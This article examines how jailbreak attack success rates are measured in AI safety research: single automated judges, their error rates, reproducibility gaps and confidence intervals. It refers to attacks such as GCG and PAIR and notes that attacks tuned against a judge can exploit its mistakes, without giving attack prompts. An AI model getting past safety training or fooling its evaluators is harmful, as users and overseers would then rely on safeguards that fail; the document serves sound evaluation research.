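# Attack success rates in AI safety research: single judges, missing confidence intervals and reproducibility

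## How an attack success rate is produced and where its errors arise

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. Researchers test this training with attacks, or "jailbreaks", which are methods of getting a model to answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure of how well an attack works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests, or "goals", for which a judge classifies the attack as a success. The judge can be a list of keywords, another model or a person.

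Researchers use the rate to show that a new attack beats older ones or that a safeguard holds, and benchmark maintainers use it to rank models. They commonly report one rate from one judge, with no margin of error. Outsiders often cannot rerun the work. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many groups withhold their prompts, keep their code closed or rely on commercial models that change over time. Critics disagree about whether the missing statistics, the unchecked judge or the missing code does the most damage.

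### From 50 goals to 64%

In a hypothetical study, researchers choose 50 harmful requests and one openly available model, the target model. They run an attack that produces one response to each request, then give the 50 responses to a judge. The judge counts 32 of them as successful attacks, and the paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 64%.

The goals in such a study usually come from a public list. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote 510 goals, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Chao and colleagues chose 100. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on 50 requests from an older list, AdvBench. The size of the invented study is therefore not unusual.

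The target model's decoding settings determine how it turns probabilities into text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero it picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one. Other settings cap the length of the response or supply standing instructions (the system prompt). Mazeika and colleagues found that the length cap alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword judges of earlier papers.

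An attack also has an attempt budget, which is the number of responses it may draw from the target model for each goal. In the invented study the budget is one, so 64% is a one-shot rate. Nguyen and colleagues allowed some of their attacks one response per goal and another up to 25. When the budget is larger than one, researchers often report a best-of-K rate, which counts a goal as a success if any of K responses passes the judge. This is a different measure from a one-shot rate.

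One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i$$

Here *n* is the number of goals. *S<sub>i</sub>* equals 1 if the judge passes at least one of the responses to goal *i* within the attempt budget, and 0 otherwise. The invented study has 32 ones and 18 zeros, so its attack success rate is 32/50, or 0.64.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the measure's name is a little misleading, because the rate normally counts goals, not attacks. A goal counts the same whether one of 25 responses is judged successful or all 25 are. *HarmBench* instead calculates, for each harmful behaviour, the share of attack prompts that elicit it.

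### What a judge checks

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines an oracle that is always right about whether a response fulfils the harmful request, and an evaluator that researchers use in its place. The paper's formula for the ASR includes only the evaluator. Ran, Liu and colleagues also reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four kinds of evaluator.

A keyword judge counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I am sorry". This method needs almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text. It was the second most common judge in the review, with 23.1% of uses. However, it does not check whether the response answers the request. When Nguyen and colleagues read one model's final responses to one of their attacks, they found that 31 of 50 only put the request back into English.

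A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give a verdict or a score, and what it checks depends on those examples. The *HarmBench* classifier receives a description of the harmful behaviour together with the response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. The classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues learned from pairs of responses in which people had picked the one they preferred, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. Some researchers use the filters that companies use for content moderation. These detect toxic language, but a harmful answer may use neutral words, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, and a toxic response may not answer the request.

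A prompted language model is a general-purpose chat model with written grading instructions. The instructions vary a good deal. Those of *JailbreakBench* ask for one overall verdict. JADES, another judge in Mu's comparison, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. StrongREJECT, which many papers use, first asks whether the response is a refusal and then asks for two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific the response is (*s*) and one for how convincing it is (*c*). The score is

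$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal thus scores zero, and the best possible answer scores one. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so a response passes if its two ratings add up to at least seven.

Human judges read the response and apply written rules. They are slow and expensive (Ran and colleagues mention a group that paid $27.50 an hour), but researchers generally measure all other judges against human verdicts, and *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) still describes human evaluation as the gold standard. Human verdicts on individual responses used this way are called reference labels.

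Two judges can both work as intended and still disagree because they define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the result contains mistakes, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. StrongREJECT gives a low score to a vague or unconvincing answer. A clumsy attempt may therefore pass under the first definition and fail under the second. The researchers in the invented study have to choose a definition before anyone can check whether 32 is the right count.

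### Errors that more data reduces

Readers mostly want to know how the attack does on harmful requests of that sort in general, and the 50 requests are a sample of them. The exact quantity that a reported number should estimate is called its estimand. For the invented study, a sensible estimand would be the probability that the attack, with one response, obtains a truly harmful answer to a request from the wider pool. Another 50 requests from the same pool might have given 29 successes, or 36, even with the same attack, model and judge.

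Responses to the same request also vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of modest size on 876 harmful requests, without any attack, and repeated each request with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between seeds for 12% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, probably because graphics processors do not do arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

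Part of that variation came from the judge. Larsen looked at requests for which a model had given the same response, letter for letter, five times at temperature zero. The judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such requests for one model, and on only 1 of 643 for another. Using three labels also makes the verdicts look somewhat less stable than they would for an ASR, where the only labels are success and failure. Across all temperatures, labels changed for 24.9% of requests on average, but for 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Changes from success to failure may also offset changes in the opposite direction, so the ASR varies less than the individual verdicts.

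Rerunning the entire invented study might produce 31 or 34 successes. Fixing the random seed only hides this variation by selecting one of the possible outcomes.

More data reduces both errors because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel. Quadrupling the number of goals halves the typical error from sampling them. Averaging ten responses to each of the same 50 goals measures the model's behavior on those goals more precisely, but doesn't show how it behaves on others. Adding new goals reduces both errors. A confidence interval (a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%) indicates how large the remaining error from chance may be.

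New goals only help, though, if they come from the population the study is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, looking closely at the ten on political activities. Answering one of the ten would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A thousand more requests of this kind would make the success rate more precise, but it would still mostly measure responses to requests that are not clear violations.

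### Errors that more data leaves in place

A judge can also err consistently in one direction, which researchers measure by comparing its verdicts with reference labels. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it marks as successes. Precision is the share of its success verdicts that are correct.

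Chao and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 64.2% for the keyword list on 300 responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the reference. Prompted judges do much better, but a judge with good overall agreement can still report many false successes. Mu gave the *JailbreakBench* instructions to a newer judge model and tested it on 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of these as successes. The judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the responses, but its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

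Suppose that eight of the 32 successes in the invented study are harmless answers that the judge mistook for harmful ones, and that the judge missed no real successes. The attack then worked on only 24 goals. Testing 5,000 goals would not reveal this error. A judge that labels one in five harmless responses as harmful does so in a test of any size, so a larger test narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value and looks more trustworthy without correcting the error. These mistakes raise the measured rate and missed successes lower it, but the two do not necessarily balance. If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, collecting several for each response averages out the variation but leaves the judge's average error unchanged.

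Adding a second judge can reveal disagreement, but determining which judge is wrong requires reference labels. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a defence, compared several judges response by response and found their verdicts only moderately correlated. Reference labels also contain some noise. The three experts who labelled responses for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time.

The experiment described in a paper may also differ from the one that was run. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, observe that in machine learning generally, page limits leave some details only in the code, and that differences between the code and the paper's description are not uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues report a small case from their own work. The StrongREJECT formula rescales the two ratings before averaging them, but a thesis on the same experiments omits the rescaling from its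 equation. Anyone who rebuilt the judge from that equation would score the same responses by a different standard. Even when a paper describes a closed commercial judge correctly, the judge can later stop matching that description because, as Mazeika and colleagues warn, its owner may change it without notice.

In the invented study, the paper might give a length cap of 512 tokens while the code stopped every response at 150. The 64% success rate would then be correct for a cap of 150 tokens, which the paper doesn't mention. Testing 100 times as many goals would not fix this error, because the code would apply the same wrong cap to every response.

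Outsiders can check for this by rerunning a study with its authors' code (a reproduction) or by rebuilding the method from the paper's text (a reimplementation). Researchers use these terms loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) found the vocabulary confused and classes rebuilding as "replicability", whereas *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's reproducibility programme, classes it as a test of whether work is "robust".

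A reproduction would probably give a rate close to 64% again, since it would use the same wrong cap. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that this result may still be wrong. Access to the code does at least let a careful reader find the cap. A reimplementation would use the 512 tokens stated in the paper and might produce a different rate, but the discrepancy alone would not reveal its cause.

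Reimplementation fails often enough to be a serious concern. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) rebuilt published methods without looking at the original code. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, he confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims for 63.5% of 255 papers, and for 85% when the original authors helped. Those papers cover machine learning in general and are now old. For attack papers in particular, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the ASR ambiguously and that the released code often doesn't compute it. A harness (shared code that runs attacks, target models and judges under fixed settings) removes many of these differences between studies, but a mistake in the harness affects every study that uses it.

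### What a reader can conclude from 64%

Without further evidence, the printed figure shows only that the paper reports a judge passing 32 of 50 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of statement descriptive. The claim that the attack works on roughly 64% of similar requests is inferential, and it needs a suitable pool of goals, an allowance for chance, a judge with known error rates and code that does what the paper says. The claim that the attack is better than a rival with a 56% success rate is evaluative. It needs all of this for both attacks, plus an argument that the two rates measure the same thing and that this thing is what "better" should mean.

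Showing that an attack can work takes much less evidence than measuring how often it works. If someone reads one of the 32 responses and finds it truly harmful, the attack has got past the model's safeguards at least once, whatever the correct percentage. That may be enough for a developer looking for weaknesses to repair.

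## Why papers report one judge and one number, and the case for doing so

Researchers have practical reasons for reporting one percentage from one judge, and there is a serious argument that this does little harm as long as everyone uses the same judge.

### How common the practice is

No readily available survey counts how many attack and defence papers use a single judge, how many check that judge against human judgement, or how many report a confidence interval. The closest figures come from two reviews of attack research and two reviews of other fields.

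Ran and colleagues come closest to counting how many papers use one judge. Their table sorts 81 papers by the kind of judge, and 59 of them (73%) appear under only one kind. The number of papers with one judge may differ, because a paper that used two prompted models would still appear only once. Conversely, one group in the review used two kinds of judge to reach a single verdict, by removing refusals with a keyword list and giving the remaining responses to GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model.

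In the same table, seven of the 66 papers listed under an automated judge also appear under human annotation, which gives a rough idea of how often people were involved. The table does not show whether those seven compared the two sets of verdicts. The human column may also omit papers that checked their judge on a small sample.

In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 attack papers published since 2022 that were highly cited or had appeared at leading conferences. Most took their goals from AdvBench and used a keyword list as the judge. Those that used a language model as judge used different ones, from the small open model Vicuna-13B to GPT-4. Ran and colleagues found keyword lists in less than a quarter of uses, probably because they did not select for well-known papers.

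The clearest count of how often papers validate their judges comes from a different field. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, which study whether a model's confidence predicts the correctness of its answers. The judges in these papers decide whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful. Automated judges were used in 61 papers, and 14 of those (23%) validated the judge against human judgements. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not identify the judge.

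*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The sample covers benchmarks of all kinds. The figure makes it plausible that attack papers often omit these methods too, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Mu, however, describes validation as common in jailbreak research, although each group does it on its own data. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of safety judges, says the usual procedure is to compare a judge's ratings with human ratings on a fixed test set. Part of the disagreement may be about who does the checking, since developers usually test a judge before release, and a researcher who later uses it on a new attack may rely on that test.

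Some recent papers check the judge on their own responses. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated verdicts. The paper reports that its judge had a precision of 0.85 (interval 0.81 to 0.88) and a true positive rate of 0.69 (interval 0.65 to 0.73). Most of the 618 were cases on which the judge had wavered or abstained, so these figures describe its performance on hard cases more than on typical ones. Huang and colleagues had two experts label 700 randomly chosen responses. Their main judge model agreed with one expert on 97% and with the other on 95%, while the experts agreed with each other on 93%.

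### Documented and inferred reasons

The cost of human labels is the best documented reason. Huang and colleagues drew their 700 responses from a set of 32,491. If a person needed one minute per response and earned $27.50 an hour, the rate one group paid, labeling the full set once would take about 540 hours and cost about $14,900. A majority vote of three people would cost three times as much.

Labelling costs can also limit the size of a study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels, 4,272 of them through a commercial labelling service, but covered only five attacks and 100 of the 400 requests in the *HarmBench* test set, because each additional attack has to be labelled for every target model. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the researchers labelled only responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. They therefore could not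 measure how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

Cost explains why researchers don't have people judge every response, but it is a weaker explanation for not having them check a sample. On the same assumptions, one person could judge 700 responses in less than 12 hours, at a cost of about $320.

A second reason is that new results need to be comparable with earlier ones. Huang and colleagues speculate that researchers keep using AdvBench and the keyword list because their predecessors did, and because readers need to compare new attacks with old ones. This is plausible, because rerunning older attacks can take many queries. In Chao and colleagues' tests for *JailbreakBench*, the GCG attack needed 256,000 queries per goal on Vicuna, while the PAIR attack needed an average of 34. A researcher who uses the same goals, target model and judge as an older paper can quote its success rate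 instead of rerunning the attack.

Benchmarks also come with judges. *JailbreakBench* supplies its judge as a function that researchers can call in two lines of code, and its leaderboard ranks attacks by that judge's verdicts. Chao and colleagues report that other researchers were using its judge instructions, goals and stored attack prompts within two months of the preliminary release. Researchers may then feel no need to test the judge themselves, though this is an inference.

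Changes to closed models are well documented too. Chao and colleagues saw the success rate of GCG on OpenAI's models fall to about 5% after they released the attack prompts, and they attribute the fall to safety patches. Anyone who repeats such an experiment months later may be testing a different model, and a closed judge can change in the same way. This probably discourages repeated runs and careful validation, since the results may soon be out of date, but the sources document only the changes, not this effect.

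One paper, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reports that sending harmful material to commercial models for a verdict frequently led to account suspensions, which made large evaluations impractical. Several groups report a milder problem, in which the judge model refuses to give a verdict. Chao and colleagues tried a small Llama 3 model (an open model from Meta) as a judge, but it often refused even with specially written instructions. Huang and colleagues chose judge models with looser restrictions for this reason, and Mu used one with its refusal training removed. A researcher looking for a second judge therefore has fewer candidates than the number of available models suggests.

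The last reason is that careful measurement is poorly rewarded, though this is only an inference. A check that uncovers false successes lowers the number in the abstract, and a confidence interval may show that a new attack is not clearly better than an old one. Unless reviewers object, an author who skips both has a stronger-looking paper. But a check can also raise the number. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator counted 494 successes among the 618 responses, while the judge counted only 402.

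Chao and colleagues answered "No" to a conference checklist's question about error bars, explaining that their evaluations were mostly deterministic and that the randomness of the attacks was beyond the scope of the paper. They used a fixed set of attack prompts and greedy decoding, so a rerun would have given nearly the same result. This argument addresses variation between runs, but not variation due to the choice of the 100 goals.

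### How HarmBench and JailbreakBench chose their judges

A shared judge can reduce several of these problems. A benchmark's maintainers pay for human labels once, choose a judge that agrees well with them, and publish it for everyone to use. *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* both took this approach in 2024.

Mazeika and colleagues trained their own judge for *HarmBench*, starting from Meta's open chat model Llama 2 13B. They reported that it agreed with human majority votes on about 93% of roughly 600 responses, a higher rate than GPT-4's. Anyone can download the judge, so its verdicts do not depend on a company's updates.

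Chao and colleagues chose among six existing judges. Their test had 300 responses, 200 from attacks and 100 harmless examples from XS-Test, a collection of innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. They added the harmless examples to see which judges would raise false alarms. The results below use the majority vote of three experts as the reference.

| Judge | Agreement | False positive rate | Harmful responses missed |
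|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (Meta's moderation model) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B, a large open chat model, as their judge and gave it instructions written for the purpose. The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, that Llama 3 70B made 28 mistakes and that GPT-4 made 29. A difference of one response is too small to show which judge is better, and Chao and colleagues do not claim that it does. They describe the two as comparable and prefer the open model because GPT-4 is expensive and its owner can change it.

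The *HarmBench* classifier reached 78% agreement here, compared with about 93% on its developers' own data. Chao and colleagues trace many of its false positives to the 100 harmless XS-Test examples. The classifier was built for attack studies, which normally contain only harmful requests, so the lower figure is not a fair estimate of its accuracy in those studies. It does show that an agreement rate measured on one set of responses may not carry over to another.

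The same caution applies to the 90.7%. Chao and colleagues validated their judge more openly than most, but 160 of the 200 attack responses came from Vicuna, and only three attacks produced them. The benchmark also uses the judge on responses from Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on any attack that outsiders submit.

### When a biased judge still ranks attacks correctly

The best argument for a single shared judge is that many readers only want to know which attack is stronger, and a judge that shifts every attack's success rate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Chao and colleagues come close to this argument when they explain their choice of judge. They wanted few false positives, and accepted that a strict judge "may systematically reduce the success rate across attack algorithms".

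The argument can be made exact for one-shot rates. Let *p* be the share of goals on which an attack truly succeeds, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. Apart from chance, the measured rate *m* is

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts the real successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts the failures that it mistakes for successes. If *t* and *f* are the same for attacks A and B, then

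$$m_A - m_B = (t-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

The better attack therefore gets the higher measured rate whenever the judge passes harmful responses more often than harmless ones. This condition is easy to meet, and all six judges in the table meet it.

Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 60% of goals and attack B on 40%. With the error rates in the table, the measured rates would be about 61% and 45% using Llama 3 70B as the judge, and about 80% and 75% using the keyword list. Even the keyword list, a very poor judge, would rank the attacks correctly, although both of its rates would be far too high.

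In the example, however, the true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 17 with the better judge and to about 5 with the keyword list. Sampling error can easily hide a 5-point gap when a study has 50 or 100 goals. A constant bias preserves the order in principle, but a bad judge makes that order harder to detect. Readers can't tell whether a reported gap could be due to chance without confidence intervals, so the case for a single judge still depends on reporting them.

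Comparing attacks with a single judge also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every attack. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 50% of goals and attack B on 45%, and the judge recognises 95% of real successes for both. If it wrongly counts 10% of A's failures as successes but 30% of B's, the measured rates are about 53% for A and 59% for B, so the weaker attack looks stronger.

This could happen because attacks fail in different ways. Huang and colleagues sorted failed responses by type and counted how many each judge wrongly passed as successes. The *HarmBench* classifier passed 13% of those that gave only general advice but 64% of those that merely rephrased the request. The difference is large, though the percentages are approximate because another language model did the sorting, and Huang and colleagues use them to promote their own judge. An attack that mostly produces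 rephrased requests when it fails, like the one described earlier whose responses often just put the request back into English, would get an inflated score from this classifier. A later section examines whether such differences reverse published rankings.

Ilia and Aziz found that a judge's errors can affect some methods more than others. They ranked seven measures of confidence, first using human verdicts and then automated ones. With poor judges, the best measure often dropped to between fourth and sixth place. This is a reason not to assume that a judge is equally biased across attacks, though it does not establish that the same happens there.

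A judge's error rates are also equal across attacks only if each attack gets the same number of attempts per goal. A judge with Llama 3 70B's false positive rate of 11.6% would count about one in nine harmless responses as a successful attack. If an attack draws ten responses for a goal, all harmless, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 71%. Errors on the same goal are probably not independent, which would lower this figure, but many attempts still create more chances for a false success than one attempt does.

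The attacks must not have been tuned to the judge either. An attack that searches for responses that the judge scores highly may find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's weaknesses. *JailbreakBench* bars anyone who submits an attack or defence from using the official judge while developing it, and the maintainers reserve the right to inspect submissions by hand for false positives. This rule doesn't cover researchers who use the judge in a paper without submitting to the benchmark.

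Finally, a shared judge makes results comparable only if it stays the same. In June 2024, Ran and colleagues named Llama Guard as the standard judge of *JailbreakBench*, but the later version of the benchmark uses Llama 3 70B. On the 300 labelled responses, Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones and Llama 3 70B missed 5.5%. The change was a clear improvement, but success rates from before and after it are not comparable, even though they are reported under the same benchmark name. Smaller differences can arise even when the model stays the same. Chao and colleagues found that running some models through a hosting service instead of locally changed success rates by up to three percentage points.

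Where these conditions hold, the defence is sound for rankings but not for the rates themselves. Knowing that all attacks are overrated equally does not tell a developer whether an attack works on 40% or 75% of requests. Nor does it help a regulator set a limit, or anyone compare rates from papers with different judges. Chao and colleagues themselves measured lower rates for GCG than earlier papers had, and attributed this mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge.

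A single judge's errors are also easier to correct if the responses are public. *JailbreakBench* stores the prompt, the response and the verdict for each submitted attack, so others can apply a better judge to the same text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* replaced the automated labels with human ones on 584 of 2,400 responses. This changed 213 labels, but success rates rose by at most six percentage points for any safeguard, and the paper's conclusion about pairs of safeguards stayed the same. The automated labels would have been good enough in that case, although nobody could have known this without the human labels.

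### What one genuine success proves

Another defence is that one genuine success is enough to reveal a weakness, whatever the attack's success rate. Such a success refutes a developer's claim that a model does not help with some kind of harmful request. Security researchers reason the same way about software. Papers on attacks seldom state this argument, but it fits those that mainly aim to report a new weakness.

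A bad judge does less damage to the claim that an attack succeeded at least once than to a reported success rate. If 65% of a judge's success verdicts are correct and its mistakes are independent, the probability that five such verdicts include at least one real success is more than 99%. If only 20% are correct, the probability is still 67%. But mistakes can have a common cause, for example when an attack produces text in a style that regularly misleads the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for one attack with a very large attempt budget, a single positive verdict gave very little confidence that the model had been broken. It is sensible for a person to read the responses until they find a real success, which is far less work than labelling all of them.

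The proof also depends on what the model would have done without the attack. Huang and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, failed to refuse about 40% of the AdvBench requests when asked directly. A harmful answer to one of those requests is a real failure of the model, but it is no evidence that the attack had any effect. A paper that relies on this defence should therefore show that the model refuses the plain request under the same settings. It should also keep the prompt and response so that others can confirm the success even if the model changes.

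Papers on defences claim that attacks now succeed rarely or never, so they cannot support their case by arguing that one genuine success is enough. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, PAIR succeeded on 71% of goals against GPT-3.5, and on 5% when a defence called SmoothLLM protected the model. The prompts used in the second test had been found against the unprotected model. Chao and colleagues point out that such a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker who knew about the defence would adapt to it. One genuine success would show that the defence is imperfect, which the 5% already suggests. To show that the defence helps, and by how much, a researcher needs the success rates with and without it, and a judge whose errors are known in both conditions.

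## The case for reporting confidence intervals

Some critics see missing statistics as the main problem. They argue that many reported improvements are so small, and based on such short tests, that chance could explain them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a "highest number is best" habit, in which researchers bold the top score without testing whether its lead is statistically significant.

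Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, compares two fictional models to show why confidence intervals matter. On a coding test with 164 questions, one model leads by 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is -1.0 to 7.2, so the lead could be due to chance. On a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, a smaller lead of 2.5 points has an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Attack studies with 50 or 100 goals have even fewer items than the coding test.

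It is unknown how many published attack comparisons would fail such a check. Miller's models are invented, and later work on this question uses simulations and general benchmarks. The argument rests mostly on arithmetic, which a reader can redo for any paper that reports the number of goals and the number of successes.

### An interval for one success rate

The invented study from the first section had 32 successes in 50 goals. Miller starts from the standard error, an estimate of how much the measured rate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new goals:

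$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{50}}\approx 0.068$$

Here *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of goals. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below *p̂* gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 77%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Fifty results may be too few for the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

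The approximation is least accurate near 0% and 100%. If an attack never succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. With one to three successes in 50 goals, the lower limit is negative.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is the one that the possible true rate would imply. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

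$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=\frac{0.678\pm 0.138}{1.077}$$

or about 50% and 76%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and updates on the 50 results, which gives almost the same limits here.

Another option is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage. For a defence that stops an attack on all 100 goals, the lower limit is 0%. The upper limit is the true rate *θ* at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

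$$(1-\theta)^{100}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta=1-0.025^{1/100}\approx 0.036$$

The data are compatible with an attack that works on up to 3.6% of such requests. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% error at the upper end and gives 3.0%, so a paper should state which it uses. Bowyer and colleagues find that Clopper-Pearson intervals are generally wider than necessary. The limits for the 32 successes would be 49% and 77%.

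Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate, after simulating tests with 15 to 100 items. The paper introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses a statistical method based on the type and amount of data and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Both papers warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average varies. Its intervals were usually too narrow on small tests.

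In the invented study, replacing the disputed normal approximation with another method moves the interval's limits by only about one percentage point. The choice of method matters much more when the attack success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

### Which goals the interval is about

A confidence interval needs a defined estimand, which is the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them.

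The two differ in which sources of chance count. If *x* is the probability that an attack succeeds on a given goal, *σ*² the variance between responses to the same goal, and *K* the number of responses per goal, Miller's analysis gives the variance of the measured rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of goals and the second from random variation in the responses. An interval for generalized accuracy must include both terms, but one for benchmark accuracy only has to include the second. The *JailbreakBench* maintainers' reason for leaving out error bars therefore holds only for benchmark accuracy.

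NIST's *New Report*, a web page that summarises the full publication, compares confidence intervals for 22 language models on three general benchmarks. The usual standard error made the intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed set of questions. It was valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, but running each question several times gave narrower intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether a paper can claim a significant difference may depend on which of the two it reports.

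Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. The mixed models gave the narrowest intervals but require additional assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average does not show. On two reasoning tasks the language models scored about 83% on average, but results varied more between questions on one task and more between repeated answers on the other. The same analysis could distinguish an attack that always works on half of the goals from one that works half of the time on every goal. Both would have a one-shot rate of 50%, but only the second would approach 100% with enough attempts.

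All these intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. Attack researchers usually write or select their goals, so the interval describes the uncertainty that a random sample of the same size would have. If they choose goals because they are easy or dramatic, the measured success rate could be further from the population's rate than the interval indicates.

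### Repeated responses and related goals

Researchers can collect ten responses for each of 50 goals and report the share of all 500 that the judge passes. Putting *n* = 500 into the formulas above would overstate how much information these responses provide, because responses to the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Each additional one therefore adds less information than a response to a new goal would.

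Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For *m* responses per goal and a correlation *ρ* between the results of two responses to the same goal, it is

$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten responses per goal and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same goal, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 responses therefore provide as much information as 500/5.5, or about 91, independent ones. At a measured rate of 64%, the naive 95% interval would be about ±4 percentage points, and the corrected one about ±10. No number of responses to these 50 goals could provide more information than 100 independent responses.

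Miller works through a milder case, in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, giving a correlation of one third. Two responses per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. A few repeats are therefore worthwhile, but further effort is better spent on new goals.

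Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can increase the standard error. In Miller's example, averaging many responses at the ordinary temperature leaves a variance of 1/12 per question. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer to a question every time, right or wrong, and the variance is 1/4. With 50 goals, the standard error would be about 7 points under greedy decoding and about 4 with averaged responses. The success rate may also change, because the model behaves differently at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the study is about the model at that temperature.

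Goals can also be related, for example when a list contains several versions of the same request. Miller found that accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another reading test.

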